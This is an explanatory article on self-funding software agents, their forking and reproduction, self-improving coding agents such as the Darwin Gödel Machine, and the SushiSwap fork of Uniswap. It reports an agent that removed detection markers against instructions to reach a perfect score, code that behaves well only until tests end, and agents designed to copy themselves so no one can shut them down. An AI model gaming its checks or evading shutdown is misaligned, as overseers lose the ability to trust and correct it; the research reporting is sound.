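# Evolutionary competition among self-maintaining software agents: forks, investment and market selection

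## What is a self-maintaining software agent?

A self-maintaining software agent is a program that earns revenue and uses it to pay for its own operation, without a person running it day to day. It sells a service, collects the money in an account it controls, uses that money to rent computers, and stops when it can no longer pay. If it earns more than it spends, it can also pay for another copy of itself. Many such programs begin to look like a population, because the copies differ, customers and investors choose among them, and some multiply while others run out of money.

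The idea comes from an online forum for users of Bitcoin, a digital currency that people and programs can hold and send without a bank. The Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* page traces the idea to a 2011 post by a forum member called julz. The programmer Gregory Maxwell replied to that post with a worked example named StorJ. Versions built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have existed since late 2024.

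### StorJ and its life cycle

Maxwell (2011), in *StorJ*, described a file-hosting site that runs itself. To share a file, a customer first sends enough bitcoin for at least 24 hours of hosting and one download, then uploads the file. Prepayment suits the program because it cannot sue customers for unpaid bills. Every day of storage and every byte transferred reduces the customer's balance. Once the balance is negative, the program refuses downloads, and it eventually deletes the file if nobody adds more bitcoin.

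The program's main expense is the server it runs on. By 2011, some hosting companies accepted bitcoin and let software open and pay for an account without human help. Each running copy, or instance, sets its prices according to its operating costs, so an instance on a cheap server can undercut one on an expensive server.

An instance with money to spare opens an account at a different hosting company and starts a child there. At first it pays only the minimum and runs a series of tests. If the child passes, the parent sends it customers, and the child pays the parent a share of its profits. After the child has operated long enough to prove itself, the parent gives up control, and the child becomes what Maxwell called a "full adult", free to have children of its own. (Maxwell also set out rules for accepting altered code and for repaying outsiders who fund a launch.)

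A parent that still has access to its child's server shuts the child down and keeps the funds if the child withholds its share or draws complaints. An adult fails when its balance runs out, because the hosting company deletes the account and the program with it. Even a profitable instance can be in trouble if its host changes the interface the program uses to give orders. Maxwell's remedy was for the instance to copy itself, along with its money and data, to hosts where its older children had survived for a long time, and to let the original lapse.

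Maxwell conceded that StorJ could not find new hosting companies by itself, because no AI of the time was good enough. It would have to buy the instructions from people.

### Hearn's self-owning car

Mike Hearn, a Bitcoin developer who had worked at Google, took up the idea in a talk at the Turing Festival in 2013. His best-known example, which he presents as a thought experiment in the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?*, is a driverless taxi that nobody owns. A passenger's phone announces a journey, nearby cars submit prices, and the passenger or the phone chooses a car by price, quality and record of completed rides. The car uses its fares to pay for fuel, insurance and repairs, and to hire programmers to improve its software. Its code limits its profit, so it keeps a modest reserve.

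Cars with surplus earnings pool them to order a new car from a factory. The new car repays this "birth loan", as Hearn calls it, from part of its profits, but from the first day it competes for passengers with the cars that funded it. That competition regulates the number of cars without anyone having to decide how large the fleet should be. While fares exceed costs, the cars accumulate money and order more cars, which leaves fewer passengers for each. When there are too many, some park and switch themselves off for a while, some drive to another city to look for work, and some run out of fuel and go for salvage.

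David Bailey, who studies the car industry at Aston Business School, told the BBC that this would not happen, because large fleets would still out-compete single cars by building and buying more cheaply. This objection is stronger for cars than for software, which costs almost nothing to copy, though a company that rents thousands of computers may well get a better price than an agent that rents one.

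### A modern definition

Language models have since filled part of the gap that Maxwell saw, because a program built on one can read a hosting company's website, write code and carry out a long series of steps. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the idea its most careful recent definition. Their self-sovereign agent is a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. It has four properties:

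- *Operational independence*: it performs tasks without a person overseeing them in real time.
- *Resource autonomy*: it obtains and spends enough money or computing credit to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- *Persistence*: it can move or copy itself between computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- *Adaptive capability*: it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

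Qu and colleagues assume that a developer sets the agent's top-level goal, such as earning revenue, and that the agent changes only its methods.

Qu and colleagues also arrange agents on four levels. A Level 1 agent can browse, write code and use other software, but a sponsor supplies its accounts and computers and can end it by stopping the process. A Level 2 agent holds its own money and covers its own costs, but it depends on one host, which can switch it off regardless of how much money it has. A Level 3 agent can start copies on other hosts and transfer its working state to them, and it persists if new copies appear faster than anyone removes them. A Level 4 agent can also rewrite its own code, test the change, and undo it if results get worse. If someone had built StorJ as designed, it would have been near Level 3, because it could have adjusted its prices but would have needed people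 to supply new code. Qu and colleagues knew of no Level 4 agent in April 2026.

### One day's accounts

The step from Level 1 to Level 2 is a matter of arithmetic. Qu and colleagues write the break-even condition as

E[R] ≥ C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where R is the agent's revenue over some period, E[R] is the amount it can expect on average, and C_op is its total operating cost over the same period. The table explains the five costs and gives each a value for an invented agent, which turns scanned invoices into spreadsheets at 40 cents apiece and handles 60 of them in a day.

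| Item | What it covers | The day's amount |
|---|---|---|
| R | 60 invoices at 40 cents | $24.00 |
| C_inf | running the language model, 15 cents an invoice | $9.00 |
| C_tool | outside software, here a text-recognition service at 5 cents an invoice | $3.00 |
| C_cloud | server and storage | $2.00 |
| C_tx | fees for sending cryptocurrency | $0.60 |
| C_retry | seven failed attempts, redone at 20 cents each | $1.40 |
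| C_op | all five costs | $16.00 |
| Surplus | R minus C_op | $8.00 |

The total is realistic for a small agent. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six language-model agents on real budgets and, when none earned enough to continue, put them on an allowance of $15 a day. One agent woke every five minutes through the night, at a few cents each time, and spent most of its daily budget on waking and going back to sleep. The invented agent avoids this cost by running its model only when an invoice arrives.

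One day's surplus of $8 is not enough to pay for a child. The agent also needs a reserve, because even an agent that breaks even on average can run out of money in a bad month. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes writing a minimum balance into a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly), and reinvesting only the money above that minimum. If the minimum is $200 and a child costs $120, the parent can afford one once it has $320. The $120 covers $42 for setup and testing and $78 for thirty days of server rent and fees while the child looks for customers. A parent that starts with $80 and has a surplus of $8 every day reaches $320 in thirty days.

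The value of creating a child depends on where its customers come from. The server and transfer fees cost $2.60 a day regardless of workload, while each invoice brings in 40 cents and costs about 22. An instance therefore needs 15 invoices a day to break even. If the child brings in 60 new invoices, the family's surplus doubles. If it instead takes half of its parent's 60, each earns $2.70 a day, and together they make less than the parent made alone. Four instances could just survive on those 60 invoices, but a fifth would put all of them at a loss. This is a small-scale version of Hearn's self-regulating fleet, and it shows that a population can grow well past the size at which it earns most.

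### Wallets, tokens and protected hardware

The money in these accounts sits in a wallet, a cryptocurrency account controlled by whoever has its secret key. The key is a long number, and the network accepts any transfer with a valid signature made with it, whether the signer is a person or a program. An agent can therefore use a wallet without passing a bank's identity checks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists the belief that a wallet makes an agent independent among the field's common misconceptions. A wallet lets a program pay without asking for approval, but whoever runs the servers can still turn them off.

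A token is a tradable unit on a blockchain. Some tokens keep a fixed value of one US dollar, which suits an agent with regular bills, but the companies that issue the main ones can freeze them. Other tokens are worth whatever buyers will pay, and an agent can issue its own to raise money.

An agent that rents a computer from a stranger faces the risk that the stranger could read the secret key from the machine's memory and empty the wallet. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that is meant to prevent this. It keeps the rest of the machine, including the owner's own software, from reading or altering what runs inside. It can also produce signed evidence of which code is running, which anyone can check remotely. Bitcoin Wiki describes how a parent agent could use an early form of this technology to fund a child agent. The child creates its key inside the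 protected area, and the parent sends the starting money only after the hardware certifies that this happened. Allen and colleagues explain that TEEs guard against hostile software, but an owner who physically tampers with the machine may still get at the secrets.

### Forks, children and lineages

A fork is a copy of an agent's code, usually altered, that someone launches and funds separately from the original. Forks can be very easy to make. Conway Research has published the code of an agent it calls an automaton, which it defines partly by the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The first command in the installation instructions downloads all of the code, and other programmers have already posted forks. The code does not include the original's secret key, so a fork starts with only the money its launcher puts in.

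Unlike a fork, a child is launched by a parent agent. Maxwell calls it a clone child if its code is unchanged and a mutant child if it is not. An agent and all its descendants form a lineage. Once an agent can reproduce, it is usually more useful to track the lineage than a single instance, because any one instance may fail while its relatives keep running.

### Who takes the profit

People often say an agent "owns itself" when a person is collecting its proceeds, and many agents have an owner in this sense. Qu and colleagues describe two ways of arranging this. The developer and all the copies may share one wallet, so the developer can halt the whole group by withdrawing the money. Alternatively, each copy may keep its own wallet and pass on a fraction of its surplus above some threshold, as a kind of tax. Taking proceeds from an agent slows its reproduction. If the invoice agent's owner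 takes $6 of the daily $8, the first child arrives after 120 days instead of 30.

An outside investor who puts up the child's $120 lets the agent launch it without waiting. If the child then does as well as its parent and hands over half its surplus, the investor gets the money back in another thirty days. Investors may have neither the key to the wallet nor any say in how the agent runs. Some have a right to part of the earnings, while others have only a token that they hope to sell for more than they paid.

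An agent with neither owner nor investors keeps everything it earns. Qu and colleagues call this the independent-wallet model and expect it to be rarer at first, because a developer gains nothing from it. Such an agent can undercut agents that have owners because it doesn't have to earn a profit for anyone, which is why Hearn thought self-owning taxis would be cheap. At 60 invoices a day, the hypothetical agent covers its costs by charging 27 cents an invoice. If it had an owner who wanted $6 a day, it would have to charge 37 cents.

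The three arrangements are hard to tell apart from outside. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a survey of programs marketed as AI investors in cryptocurrency, found that the vast majority did not trade autonomously. Four of the projects had public blockchain addresses, so anyone could follow their transactions, but even for these the survey could not establish whether a person was approving each trade.

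## How can an agent's code be copied and improved?

### What a copy inherits

A parent agent and an outsider can copy the same code and end up with very different businesses. The parent can read everything the running program uses, so it can give its child memory, money and customers along with the code. An outsider who forks the code gets only what the developer has published, usually the program, its tools and its prompts (the written instructions for a language model). A software licence may restrict what the outsider does with them.

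| | Child launched by its parent | Fork launched by an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Code, prompts and tools | yes | yes, if they are public |
| Memory | if the parent passes it on | only if someone publishes or leaks it |
| Starting money | from the parent or an investor | from whoever launches the fork |
| Customers | the parent can refer some | must find its own |
| Reputation | the parent can vouch for it | starts with none |
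| Secret key held in a TEE | makes a new one | makes a new one |

In Maxwell's account, customers are the valuable part of this list. Anyone could start a file-hosting site without StorJ's help. The reason to fund a StorJ child instead is that the parent sends it business. Memory can matter too. If the invoice agent has kept notes on each customer's invoice layout, a fork without those notes will make mistakes that the original no longer makes.

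The wallet is a special case, because copying its secret key produces two programs that can spend the same balance. Maxwell's design therefore copies a wallet only when an instance is abandoning a host, and even then the instance may split itself among several new hosts so that one thief cannot take everything.

### How StorJ would buy new code

StorJ could neither write new code nor judge it. Maxwell's solution was to make outsiders back their code with their own money:

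1. An instance that can afford a child announces that it wants offers. An offer contains a script for setting up on a new host, and it may also contain changes to StorJ's own code.
2. The person making the offer puts up the full cost of launching the child, and something extra.
3. The parent runs any new code in a simulation.
4. If the code passes, the parent launches the child on StorJ's usual probation, so the investor loses the money if the child cheats or draws complaints. At first the parent relays customers' traffic so that it can watch how the child treats them, and later it sends them directly.
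5. Before it releases the child, the parent repays the investor with interest and keeps some of the money.

If a child costs $120 to launch and the parent demands $150, a dishonest programmer profits only when the child can steal more than $150 before the parent notices. StorJ's customers can pay for as little as a day at a time, so there may not be that much to steal. Maxwell thought the parent had "fairly little to lose" from a malicious child, and suggested protecting the accounting code from any change.

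He also expected parents to trust clone children more than mutant ones. A clone runs code that has already served customers, so the main unknown is the new host. A mutant's code is also untested, so the parent has reason to relay its traffic for longer.

Maxwell raised the main objection to this scheme himself. It is very hard to stop code from detecting that it is in a simulation, and code that detects this can behave well until the simulation ends. For instance, a program could check whether the payments it receives appear on the real Bitcoin ledger. The trial with real customers helps, but a program can behave well through that too, and the parent can no longer shut it down after its release, so the scheme protects the child's later customers less well than it protects the parent's money.

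### Trying new code on paying customers

Bitcoin Wiki describes another route, in which a running agent upgrades itself. The agent hires a programmer and places the payment with a mediator. It then runs an A/B test, giving some users the new version while the rest keep the old one. For example, it might show a redesigned interface to 10% of users to see whether they upload or download more files. The mediator pays the programmer only if the result is positive.

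During the test, the new code runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that gives it access only to what it needs, so it cannot reach the wallet. If enough of the agent's long-term customers review and sign the code, the agent releases it from the sandbox and lets it change any part of the program.

Testing with real customers avoids the problem of code that recognises a simulation. However, the test measures only what the agent counts, and code written to steal later could still increase uploads now. The customers' signatures are meant to detect such code, but one person could open many accounts and wait until they all count as long-term customers.

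Small agents would also learn slowly. The invoice agent handles 60 invoices a day and fails on about 12% of them at the first attempt. If it sent a tenth of its invoices to new code that halved the failure rate, the new code would have to handle about 150 invoices before the agent had an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual standard of statistical significance. That would take 25 days.

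### Agents made of text

Language models can now write the code changes that StorJ had to buy, and they have also reduced how much an agent needs to copy. OpenClaw, a free program for running agents that became popular in early 2026, keeps what is distinctive about each agent in a few text files. These total about 50 kilobytes, or roughly 8,000 words, according to the 2026 essay *Personality Self-Replicators*. Everything else is free to download. OpenClaw's code had 51,000 forks when the essay appeared, though many of those copies may never have run an agent.

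In the essay, a user gives such an agent access to an account at a hosting company and asks it to copy itself. The agent rents a server, downloads OpenClaw, transfers its own text files and starts the program. Even with its history and to-do list, the files might total one megabyte, which takes about a second to send over a slow home connection. The weights of a large language model, which are the numbers that training produces, take up about a million times as much space.

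Changing such an agent is just as easy. Adding a single line to its files is a mutation, and the agent may add that line itself while it works. Anyone can also combine parts of two agents' files to make a third agent, so a lineage need not have clear boundaries.

The copy is small because it doesn't include the language model. Each copy sends text to a model on someone else's computers and pays for every reply. If the supplier raises its prices, blocks such agents or withdraws the model, every copy that uses the model is affected at once. StorJ's children were spread across several hosting companies, so they didn't depend on a single supplier. An agent can switch to another model, including one whose weights anyone can download, but its instructions may not work as well with the new model.

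### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how far agents can improve by rewriting their own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are not possible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead.

They began with one simple programming agent: a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Only the code around the model, often called a harness or scaffold, could change.

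Every agent that still works goes into an archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. In each round, the system draws parents from the archive at random, with the odds depending on a weight:

w = s × h, where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) and h = 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of test tasks that the agent solves, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The s term rises with α, and the h term falls as n grows. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system picks it almost three times as often. An agent that solves only 20% still gets 0.05 if it has no children.

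To begin the self-modification, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a programmer. The parent then carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes its child. The child attempts ten tasks to test whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more; if not, the system discards it. On one of the two benchmarks, about half of the children could still edit code.

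That benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problem reports from Python software projects. The other, Polyglot, has shorter exercises in six programming languages. Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each, and also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
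| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

These scores come from subsets of the tasks. On the whole of Polyglot, the gain was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The archive made the most difference. Without it, one bad change damaged everything that followed, and the agents hardly improved. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have thrown them away. Self-modification contributed less. When the unchanged starting agent wrote all the changes, SWE-bench scores still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. The full system also cost about $22,000 per SWE-bench run, compared with $10,000 without self-modification, so some of its lead may come from the extra spending.

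The useful changes were ordinary engineering. The starting agent could edit a file only by replacing all of it, and a descendant added a way to replace a single passage. Another change made the agent try again if it had produced an empty answer or altered only the test files. Later agents made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one.

Zhang and colleagues also moved the best agents' code to other models, as a fork might do to avoid an expensive supplier. On SWE-bench, the evolved code raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5% and that of OpenAI's o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0%. The code evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini was much less portable, raising the two Claude models' scores by little more than a point each.

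A SWE-bench run took about two weeks. At a surplus of $8 a day, the invoice agent would need seven and a half years to pay for one. Forking the result costs almost nothing because Zhang and colleagues have published their code. An agent that pays for such a search and publishes the result also pays for its competitors' improvements. Searches can cost much less where testing is cheaper. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 on SWE-bench and $5 on Polyglot.

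### Passing the test without doing the job

A smaller experiment by Zhang and colleagues is a modern example of Maxwell's worry about testing. Claude sometimes wrote out an invented tool result as plain text instead of using the tool. The researchers set the system to fix this, and had the agent's code add special markers to the record of every real tool use. A marker in the model's own text meant that the model was imitating a tool.

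One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers used to detect invented results, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The detector could then no longer catch those results. Another agent made real progress on the problem but scored 1.67, so selection by score alone would have favored the agent that cheated.

Maxwell had imagined a dishonest programmer whose code recognises a test, but here nobody intended to cheat and the code did not need to recognise anything. This kind of cheating was more common when the researchers left the checking code visible to the agents than when they hid it.

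### Successors in 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine benefits from the fact that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at rewriting itself, which isn't true of tasks such as reading invoices. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried the original system on two other tasks, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for training simulated robots. Its median score was zero on both. After people rewrote its improvement instructions for each task, it scored 0.59 on papers and 0.35 on robots. A new version that could edit its own improvement procedure scored 0.71 and 0.37 without that help. Its lead over the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant, and part of its progress on papers came from learning to give answers in the required format.

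In the original system, each agent learns only from its own record, but other successors let lineages learn from each other. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) selected two parents at a time and gave each parent the records of both. With newer models, their system scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that used the same models and produced about as many agents.

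In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026), an agent that failed a task studied how an agent from another lineage approached it, then wrote its own version of whatever had helped. Combined with comparisons across several tasks, this raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model. Anyone can download that model's weights, so a fork could take both the evolved code and the model and not depend on a model supplier. Competitors could also use the method without copying any code if they could see detailed records of each other's work.

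### Improvements that cost money

A new version of an agent can score higher on average and still be worse at some tasks. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied four methods of evolving code to two starting agents, on banking tasks and on programming tasks. They ran each of the 16 resulting agents eight times. Eleven succeeded more often on average than the agent they came from, but all 16 could no longer solve some tasks that their ancestor had solved at least once. One agent's average rose by 5.2 points even though it could no longer solve ten such tasks. A customer who depends on one of those ten would be better off with the old version.

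The best-scoring agent was not the best parent in any of the four groups that Wang and colleagues examined. The Darwin Gödel Machine likewise produced weaker results when the best agent was always the parent. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) responds to this problem by judging a potential parent on the results of all its descendants.

Some of the apparent progress may come from more computing rather than better code. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter comparison, giving the original agent the same budget for repeated attempts. Wang and colleagues cite similar earlier research that found no consistent advantage for evolved code, but in their own experiments, ten of the 16 agents became more reliable on tasks not used in the search.

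For an agent that pays its own bills, the running cost matters as much as the score. Of the 11 agents that became more reliable, eight cost more per attempt. The higher cost can be worth paying if the agent then needs fewer attempts, as happened in one of the banking cases, but it can also exceed what the improvement saves. For example, a fork of the invoice agent might eliminate all seven daily failures and save the $1.40 spent on redoing them. If the new code raises the model's running cost from 15 to 20 cents an invoice, the fork spends an extra $3.00 a day. Its customers get better service, but its surplus falls from $8.00 to $6.40 a day, and it needs 38 days instead of 30 to afford its first child.

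## How does money move from one fork to another?

With $120 from an investor, the improved fork of the invoice agent could launch its first child today instead of saving for 38 days. Outside money can therefore spread an agent's code much faster than its earnings would, but it can also keep an inferior agent running. How fast one fork displaces another depends largely on how easily investors can move their money between them.

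### Lending to a StorJ child

StorJ's investors could not easily switch between forks, because each lent money for one particular child, and under Maxwell's contract the parent repaid them only once that child had proved itself. Suppose an investor lends $150 at 10% interest for a child that costs $120 to launch. The parent has $30 left after the launch and owes $165, so it has to collect $135 from the child. If the child earns $8 a day and hands over half, the parent can repay the loan after 34 days. The investor can lend the money to a different lineage only after that, which in this example means about once every five weeks.

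Investors would fund a StorJ child mainly for the customers its parent refers, though Maxwell noted that funding one also takes very little of their time. Referrals favour established lineages, because a fork with better code but few customers has few to refer. Such a fork would probably have to offer its investors higher interest.

### Shared, separate and taxed wallets

Money can also move between an agent's own copies, depending on which of the wallet arrangements described by Qu and colleagues they use. For example, two copies of the invoice agent might each have $78, with one running a surplus of $8 a day and the other losing $3 a day.

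| Arrangement | The successful copy | The losing copy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate wallets | keeps its $8 a day | runs out of money after 26 days |
| One shared wallet | pays in $8 a day | draws out $3 a day for as long as the other copy earns it |
| Separate wallets with a 25% tax | keeps $6 and sends $2 to the developer | runs out after 26 days unless the developer rescues it |

A shared wallet can fund a new copy for the weeks it spends looking for customers. It can also keep bad code running indefinitely, which slows selection within the lineage. A developer who collects a tax acts as an investor and might spend the $2 a day on more copies of the successful agent or on a different agent.

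Outsiders can invest in an agent that sells its own token, as agents in the breeding experiment Spore.fun did. The first buyers pay the agent. When they resell, the new buyers pay them, and the agent's balance does not change. A falling price hurts the agent mainly when it next tries to raise money, or if it holds its own tokens as a reserve. So an original may still have enough money to run for months after investors swap its token for a fork's.

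### Compounding and switching

Suppose an original agent has 99% of the capital and a fork has 1%. The original returns 2% a month, the fork returns 3%, and both reinvest everything. They draw level after n months, where

99 × 1.02^n = 1 × 1.03^n, so n = ln 99 / ln(1.03 / 1.02) ≈ 471

That is 39 years. Even a fork that returned 6% a month, three times as much as the original, would need ten years.

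Now suppose investors move 5% of the original's remaining capital to the fork every month. Ignoring returns, the original has 99 × 0.95^n left after n months, which falls below 50 in the fourteenth month. With returns included, this happens only one month earlier.

| How money moves, with returns included | Months until the fork is larger |
|---|---|
| Reinvestment only | 471 |
| 1% of the original's capital switches each month | 55 |
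| 5% of the original's capital switches each month | 13 |
| Nobody withdraws, but new investment worth 5% of the combined capital goes to the fork each month | 14 |

The last row applies to agents whose investors cannot withdraw, such as StorJ's lenders. New money alone can put the fork ahead in just over a year.

These rates are invented, and real investors would not switch so steadily. Small agents with many unserved customers might grow much faster than 3% a month, but if both agents do, the fork still catches up slowly. Unless the fork's returns are far higher than the original's, the speed of selection depends more on investors switching than on compounding. Switching can also favour the worse agent, because returns are an unreliable guide to quality and investors may not be following returns at all.

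### How SushiSwap drew deposits from Uniswap

The best-documented case of investors moving to a fork involves two cryptocurrency exchanges, Uniswap and SushiSwap. Both are protocols, sets of smart contracts that people write, promote and govern, rather than autonomous agents. They also have no server bill, because whoever sends a transaction pays the blockchain's fee, so an exchange can stay online after losing its deposits, whereas an agent would soon stop. The case is still useful because they ran almost identical code and anyone can look up their deposits on a public ledger.

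Uniswap, which Hayden Adams launched in 2018, lets people swap one token for another without waiting for someone who wants the opposite trade. Investors deposit pairs of tokens in a pool, and traders swap against the pool for a 0.3% fee, which in 2020 went entirely to the depositors. Larger pools give traders better prices because each trade changes the balance of tokens less. Anyone could copy Uniswap's code, but a copy started with empty pools.

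In late August 2020, a developer using the name Chef Nomi launched SushiSwap, a fork of Uniswap whose main addition was a token called SUSHI. Uniswap gives depositors tokens that serve as receipts, and whoever holds a receipt can redeem it for the deposit. SushiSwap paid depositors in SUSHI for handing over their receipts. The cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk reported that SushiSwap would issue 1,000 SUSHI with every new block of the Ethereum blockchain for about two weeks, and 100 per block after that.

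At first this made Uniswap bigger, because people deposited money there to get receipts. Glassnode's *Sushi vs. Unicorn*, published before the migration, reported that Uniswap's deposits had risen from $300 million to $1.8 billion and that 71% of them were pledged to SushiSwap. On 9 September SushiSwap's contract began redeeming the receipts it held, moving the tokens behind them into its own pools and giving the depositors new receipts. This moved about $830 million from Uniswap to SushiSwap. The industry calls this tactic a "vampire attack", according to *SoK*, a survey of such exchanges by Xu, Paruch and colleagues (2021).

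According to Glassnode, payments at the lower rate came to 650,000 SUSHI a day, so payments at the higher rate came to 6.5 million. With SUSHI at about $3 on the day of the migration, that was worth $19.5 million a day, or 2.3% of the $830 million. By comparison, the fork in the example above beat its original by one percentage point in a month.

SushiSwap attracted depositors even though it paid them a smaller share of each trade than Uniswap did. Traders paid 0.3% on both exchanges, but on SushiSwap only 0.25% went to depositors, and the other 0.05% went to holders of SUSHI. Many depositors also stayed through a scandal. CoinDesk reported that SushiSwap's creators had sold their SUSHI for an estimated $13 million the weekend before the migration, and that Chef Nomi had handed control to Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the exchange FTX.

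### After the rewards fell

SushiSwap held $1.46 billion on Saturday 12 September, when it cut its rewards to 100 SUSHI per block. De (2020), in *Uniswap Takes Lead Over SushiSwap*, reported that SushiSwap's deposits fell to $885 million in less than 24 hours. That 39% drop in a day is much faster than the example's 5% a month. Uniswap regained the lead with nearly $955 million, about three times what it had held before SushiSwap appeared.

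Uniswap then launched its own token, UNI, on 16 September and gave at least 400 UNI to everyone who had used the exchange before September. The Swiss news site CVJ.CH valued this gift at about $1,200 per person. Uniswap also paid UNI to depositors in four of its pools for two months.

In *Token Incentives and Platform Competition*, Liu, Chen and Zhu (2022) used data from August to November 2020 to compare 28 Uniswap pools whose token pairs earned SUSHI on SushiSwap with 117 similar pools whose pairs did not. SushiSwap's rewards increased deposits in the 28 Uniswap pools by about 36%. The number of depositors rose, although the average depositor may have kept less money there. Some of the increase was automatic, because at first people had to deposit in Uniswap to earn SUSHI, but the increase lasted until the end of the study. The competition brought new investors to both exchanges, unlike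 in the capital example, where the original loses every dollar that switches to the fork.

SushiSwap was one of many copies. *Serial Scammers and Attack of the Clones* (Huynh, Cervenjak and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 650 exchanges forked from version 2 of Uniswap. One of the most successful, PancakeSwap, runs on a faster and cheaper blockchain than Ethereum, where it did not have to compete with Uniswap directly. By 2022 it held over $4 billion, and Uniswap held over $6 billion (Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues, 2022, *Token Spammers, Rug Pulls, and SniperBots*). Like the invoice agent's child, a fork does best if it finds customers the original does not already serve.

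No case involving self-maintaining agents is as well documented, even from 2025 and 2026. OpenClaw's code has tens of thousands of forks, but it is a free tool whose users pay to run their own copies. Whoever launches a fork of Conway Research's automaton also provides its starting money. Investors in agents may be slower to move their money than SushiSwap's depositors, who could withdraw at any time and knew almost exactly what the copied code would do.

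### Who pays for improvement?

Uniswap had raised more than $11 million from venture capital investors, and SushiSwap got the resulting code for free. Any fork can copy the original's code this way and drop whatever fee the original charges to pay for development. This lowers prices but leaves less money for the next improvement.

Suppose the invoice agent pays a programmer $6 a day. It has to charge 37 cents an invoice, while a fork that copies the programmer's work can charge 27. If a third of the customers leave for the fork, the original handles 40 invoices a day but still pays $2.60 for its server and transfer fees. The amount left for the programmer falls from about $6 to $3.27, and would fall to nothing if the original handled fewer than 18 invoices a day.

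Fritsch, Käser and Wattenhofer (2022), in *The Economics of Automated Market Makers*, worked out how much an exchange can charge under this threat. Let t be the share of trading fees that the exchange keeps for itself, and s the share of trade that is loyal to it and stays whatever happens. A fork with the same trading fee keeps nothing and passes everything on to its depositors. Depositors who stay with the original share a fraction 1 − t of the fees on all trade. The first depositors to leave get all of their part of the fees, but the fork can compete only for the fraction 1 − s of trade that is not loyal. Nobody gains by leaving as long as

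1 − t ≥ 1 − s, which means t ≤ s

If 10% of trade is loyal, the exchange can keep up to 10% of the fees without losing any deposits. If none is loyal, any charge drives every depositor to the fork. If 10% of trade is loyal and depositors also stay until the fork pays over 10% more, the exchange can keep 1 − 0.9/1.1, or about 18%, of the fees. Loyal users in this model include traders who have never heard of the fork and depositors who think it is riskier.

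Uniswap's protocol kept none of the trading fees for its first seven years. In December 2025, holders of the UNI token voted 125 million to 742 to let it take a share, according to Coinspeaker's *Uniswap Approves 100M UNI Burn, Activates Fee Switch* (2025). The protocol now takes between a sixth and a quarter of the fees in the affected pools, according to DL News, and depositors get the rest.

The protocol uses this charge to destroy UNI tokens, which makes the remaining ones scarcer. Development has a separate budget of 20 million UNI a year, according to Coin Metrics' *Uniswap Flips the Fee Switch*. At the mid-2026 price of $4, that is worth about $80 million. In effect, UNI's holders pay for development by accepting more tokens in circulation, and the trading fees compensate them.

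In mid-2026 Uniswap extended the charge to version 4, its newest. The Defiant's *Uniswap Protocol Revenue Nearly Triples After v4 Fee Switch* put the total at about $325,000 a day and reported complaints from depositors and the founders of rival exchanges, who said the charge took money from depositors. Most traders do not seem to have left. Uniswap handled about $65.5 billion of trades in the 30 days to 24 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Uniswap V4 Leads V3 by $674 Million in 30-Day Trading*. That figure fits the prediction that an exchange with loyal users can keep part of its fees, though some business may have gone elsewhere.

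Version 2, which more than 650 exchanges copied, accounted for only 0.9% of that trade. Uniswap's users had moved to newer versions, which suggests that an original can also be defended by improving it until the copied version is out of date. This works only while somebody pays for the improvements.

### Reputation and secrets

Investors have good reason to distrust new copies. In a fraud known as a rug pull, someone creates a token, pairs it with a valuable one in a pool, waits for other people to buy it, and then withdraws the valuable tokens. Huynh and colleagues found that 45% of all pools on version 2 of Uniswap and 28% of those on PancakeSwap matched the pattern of a rug pull completed within a day. The scammers reused their code, so tokens from the same group of linked accounts were on average more than 70% similar. Other scammers copy a reputable token's name. Xu and colleagues describe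 an imitation of the token AMPL. The imitation's creator put 150 ether (Ethereum's currency) into a pool and took out 153.81 ether 35 minutes later.

These scams copy tokens rather than exchanges or agents, but agents are also easy to copy. An investor who always moved to the fork with the highest advertised return would soon lend to a scammer. This risk gives an established agent some of the loyalty that Fritsch and colleagues describe. Its wallet address has a public history of payments, and a fork cannot take over that address without the secret key.

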